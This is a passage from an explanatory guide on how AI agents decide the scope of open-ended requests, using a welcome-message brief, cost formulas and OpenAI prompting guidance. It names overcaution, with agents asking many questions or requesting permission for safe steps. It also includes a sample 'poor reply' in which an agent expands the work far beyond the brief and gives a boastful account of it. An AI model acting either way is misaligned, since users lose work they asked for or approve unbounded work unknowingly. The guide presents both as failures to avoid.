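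2. Look for one question whose answer would change the size of the job. "Do some customers need different wording?" could turn six messages into hundreds. "Do you prefer 'Hi' or 'Hello'?" changes one word, so the agent should choose for itself.
3. Produce a first complete version. Here that means six messages, each with the user's name and a working link to the set-up page.
4. List possible extensions without starting them.
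5. Stop, by sending a reply that contains no tool call.

The fourth step keeps *m* in the task-creation formula at zero, because only the user can turn an idea into a task.

The agent still has to decide whether to ask its question before or after writing. Let *p* be the chance that its reading is wrong, *W* the cost of the work that would then be wasted, and *Q* the cost of interrupting the user. Asking first is worthwhile when

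*p* × *W* > *Q*.

Suppose an interruption costs 50 cents of the user's time and the agent has a 50% chance of being wrong. Six messages at 5 cents each cost 30 cents, so the expected waste is 15 cents, and the agent should write them and send the question with the result. All 1,440 messages would cost $72, with an expected waste of $36, so the agent should ask first. At 20 messages, the expected waste equals the cost of the interruption.

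*W* must also include harm that is hard to undo. The harm from sending one bad message to 48,000 people could far outweigh the work of writing it, so the agent should ask before it sends anything.

*Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's current guide for developers, recommends a similar order. The model should first complete the work it already has permission to do, so the user can approve a concrete result. A good reply to the welcome-message brief might read as follows.

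> I took "every user in every context" to mean one message that anyone can receive, in each of the app's six languages. The English version is:
>
> "Welcome, {name}! Your account is ready. Set it up here: {link}"
>
> It has 50 characters plus the name and the link, so it should fit every channel. The other five languages are in welcome.txt. I haven't sent or published anything, and a native speaker should read the translations first.
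>
> Does any group of customers need different wording? Each group would add six messages.
>
> I haven't started a more formal version or one for people who return after a long absence, but you could ask for either.

A poor reply might read like this.

> I've built a complete welcome-message framework! So far it has 85 messages for different languages and customer types, plus a tone-of-voice guide and a testing plan. I've also started on versions for tablets and offline users. There is still plenty of room for improvement. Shall I keep going?

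The user asked for a message but can't see one in the reply. The reply also leaves out how the agent interpreted the brief, so the user can't easily correct a misreading. The closing question is the worst part, because a quick "yes" would approve unlimited work. In the good reply, the user knows that each new group means six more messages.

An agent can also fail by asking twelve questions about the brand, the audience and the competition before it writes anything. That run would be short, but the user would come back to a list of questions instead of a draft.

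If nobody is available to answer, the agent should keep to the narrower interpretation of the task and include its question in the final report. The company can order more messages the next day, but it can't recover money spent on ones it didn't want.

### Wording that pushes a model towards excess

One forceful phrase in the brief or in the developer's standing instructions can override a sensible default. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* includes an example from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Under a label that began with "maximize", Cursor's instructions told the model to "Be THOROUGH when gathering information" and to get the "FULL picture" before replying.

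Cursor's instruction had worked with older models, which needed encouragement to look at enough material. GPT-5 was thorough by default, and on smaller tasks the instruction often made it search repeatedly when it could have answered without searching. Cursor removed "maximize" from the label and softened the rest, and GPT-5 then made better decisions about when to search.

The guide gives no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown. Still, the example suggests that companies should review their standing instructions whenever they change models, because an instruction that corrects one model's habits can cause the opposite problem in the next.

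One set of OpenAI's sample instructions for GPT-5, meant to make the model more persistent, tells it to stop only when it is "sure that the problem is solved" and never to hand the task back because of uncertainty. That could help with a failing test, but it would suit the welcome message badly, because an agent can never be sure that a greeting is perfect and these instructions also keep it from asking.

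Another sample prompt, for building a web app in one attempt, has the model write a private rubric with five to seven categories and start again if its answer doesn't get top marks in all of them. According to OpenAI, early users found that prompts like this improved the results. But if each draft had an independent 80% chance of top marks in each of seven categories, the model would need about five attempts on average. At 50% per category, it would need 128. Limiting it to one revision would keep the self-criticism without requiring a perfect score.

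The same guide has instructions for making GPT-5 less eager. One is to stop searching once the model can name the exact content to change. Another limits the model to two tool calls and lets it answer "even if it might not be fully correct". That permission matters because the model can't follow both a strict limit and a demand for perfection. OpenAI warns that GPT-5 spends extra reasoning tokens trying to reconcile such contradictions.

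OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends shorter standing instructions for the later GPT-5.6 models. In a sample of the company's internal coding tests, shorter instructions improved scores by roughly 10–15% and reduced total tokens by 41–66%. OpenAI calls these figures directional. Part of the token saving may come from sending the model a shorter text on every turn, so the figures don't show how much unnecessary work the agents avoided.

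According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra tends to test code thoroughly before treating a task as complete, which can mean broader tests than a small change needs. OpenAI suggests instructing it to run the required checks, then repeat or widen them only if a new change, a failure or an unresolved concern justifies it. The welcome-message agent could likewise recheck a message only after changing it.

But other sample instructions in the Astra guide encourage more work. One is not to settle for a "helpful enough" solution to save time or tokens. Another is to delegate work that can run in parallel if this could "save time or improve quality". Both address real complaints about agents that do too little. But when a greeting has no definition of done, an extra sub-agent could always improve its quality, and the delegation instruction would provide the explicit permission that the Model Spec requires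 for starting one.

A company can counter such wording with a standing instruction of its own.

If a request has no stated end, the agent should choose the smallest interpretation that serves the request's purpose and say what it chose. It should deliver one complete version, list up to five possible extensions without starting them, and then stop.

An instruction to ask for approval should appear only once. OpenAI reports that repeating phrases such as "ask first" or "wait for approval" can make GPT-5.6 request permission for safe, expected steps.

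### When the user really does want everything

Stopping after a first version will frustrate some users. Cursor found that GPT-5 occasionally paused to ask for clarification or next steps, which got in the way on longer tasks. Cursor told the model to make the change and let users judge it, since they could reject any edit. GPT-6 Astra asks for clarification more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledges that Astra may stop when users expect it to make reasonable assumptions and continue.

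Some briefs also call for exhaustive work. The developer who wanted a list of every place where data could leak between requests would have had little use for a report that gave only the first leak and some ideas for finding more. Both that brief and the welcome-message brief contain the word "every", so the agent has to judge from the context whether the work should be exhaustive.

| Signal | Points to a first version | Points to exhaustive work |
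|---|---|---|
| What "every" refers to | An open set, such as all possible users | A closed set, such as the files in one program |
| Cost of missing one | Someone gets a slightly dull greeting | A customer's data leaks |
| How the user will use the result | They will pick or send one text | They need the whole list |
| Limits set for this task | None, or a few minutes | A budget and deadline that fit a long run |

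A large budget is a weak signal by itself, because a company's monthly allowance isn't an estimate of what one greeting deserves.

The signals can also conflict. A request to find every risk in a product launch is serious, but the list of possible risks has no clear end. The agent could set its own boundary, such as one pass through each of the launch plan's twelve sections, and state it in the report. The user would get a thorough search and know where it ended.

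Whether the agent should ask or act depends more on the next action than on the size of the job. In its GPT-5 guide, OpenAI recommends that a shopping agent ask readily before paying but hardly ever before searching. Under the sample policy for GPT-5.6, an agent asked for a review or an explanation reports and changes nothing. An agent asked to build or fix something does the local work without asking, but needs confirmation for purchases, destructive actions, changes to outside systems and "a material expansion of scope". Going from six welcome messages to 1,440 would be such an expansion.

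When the signals leave the agent unsure, delivering too little is usually a less expensive mistake than delivering too much, so the agent should default to the smaller job. In the earlier example, if six messages are too few, the user has to send another request, which costs 50 cents of their time. Writing all 1,440 when six would have been enough wastes $71.70, not counting the time anyone spends reading the extra messages. Delivering too little becomes the more expensive mistake if the company needs every version by nine the next morning and nobody will see a question overnight. In that case, whoever writes the brief should attach the list of contexts before going home.
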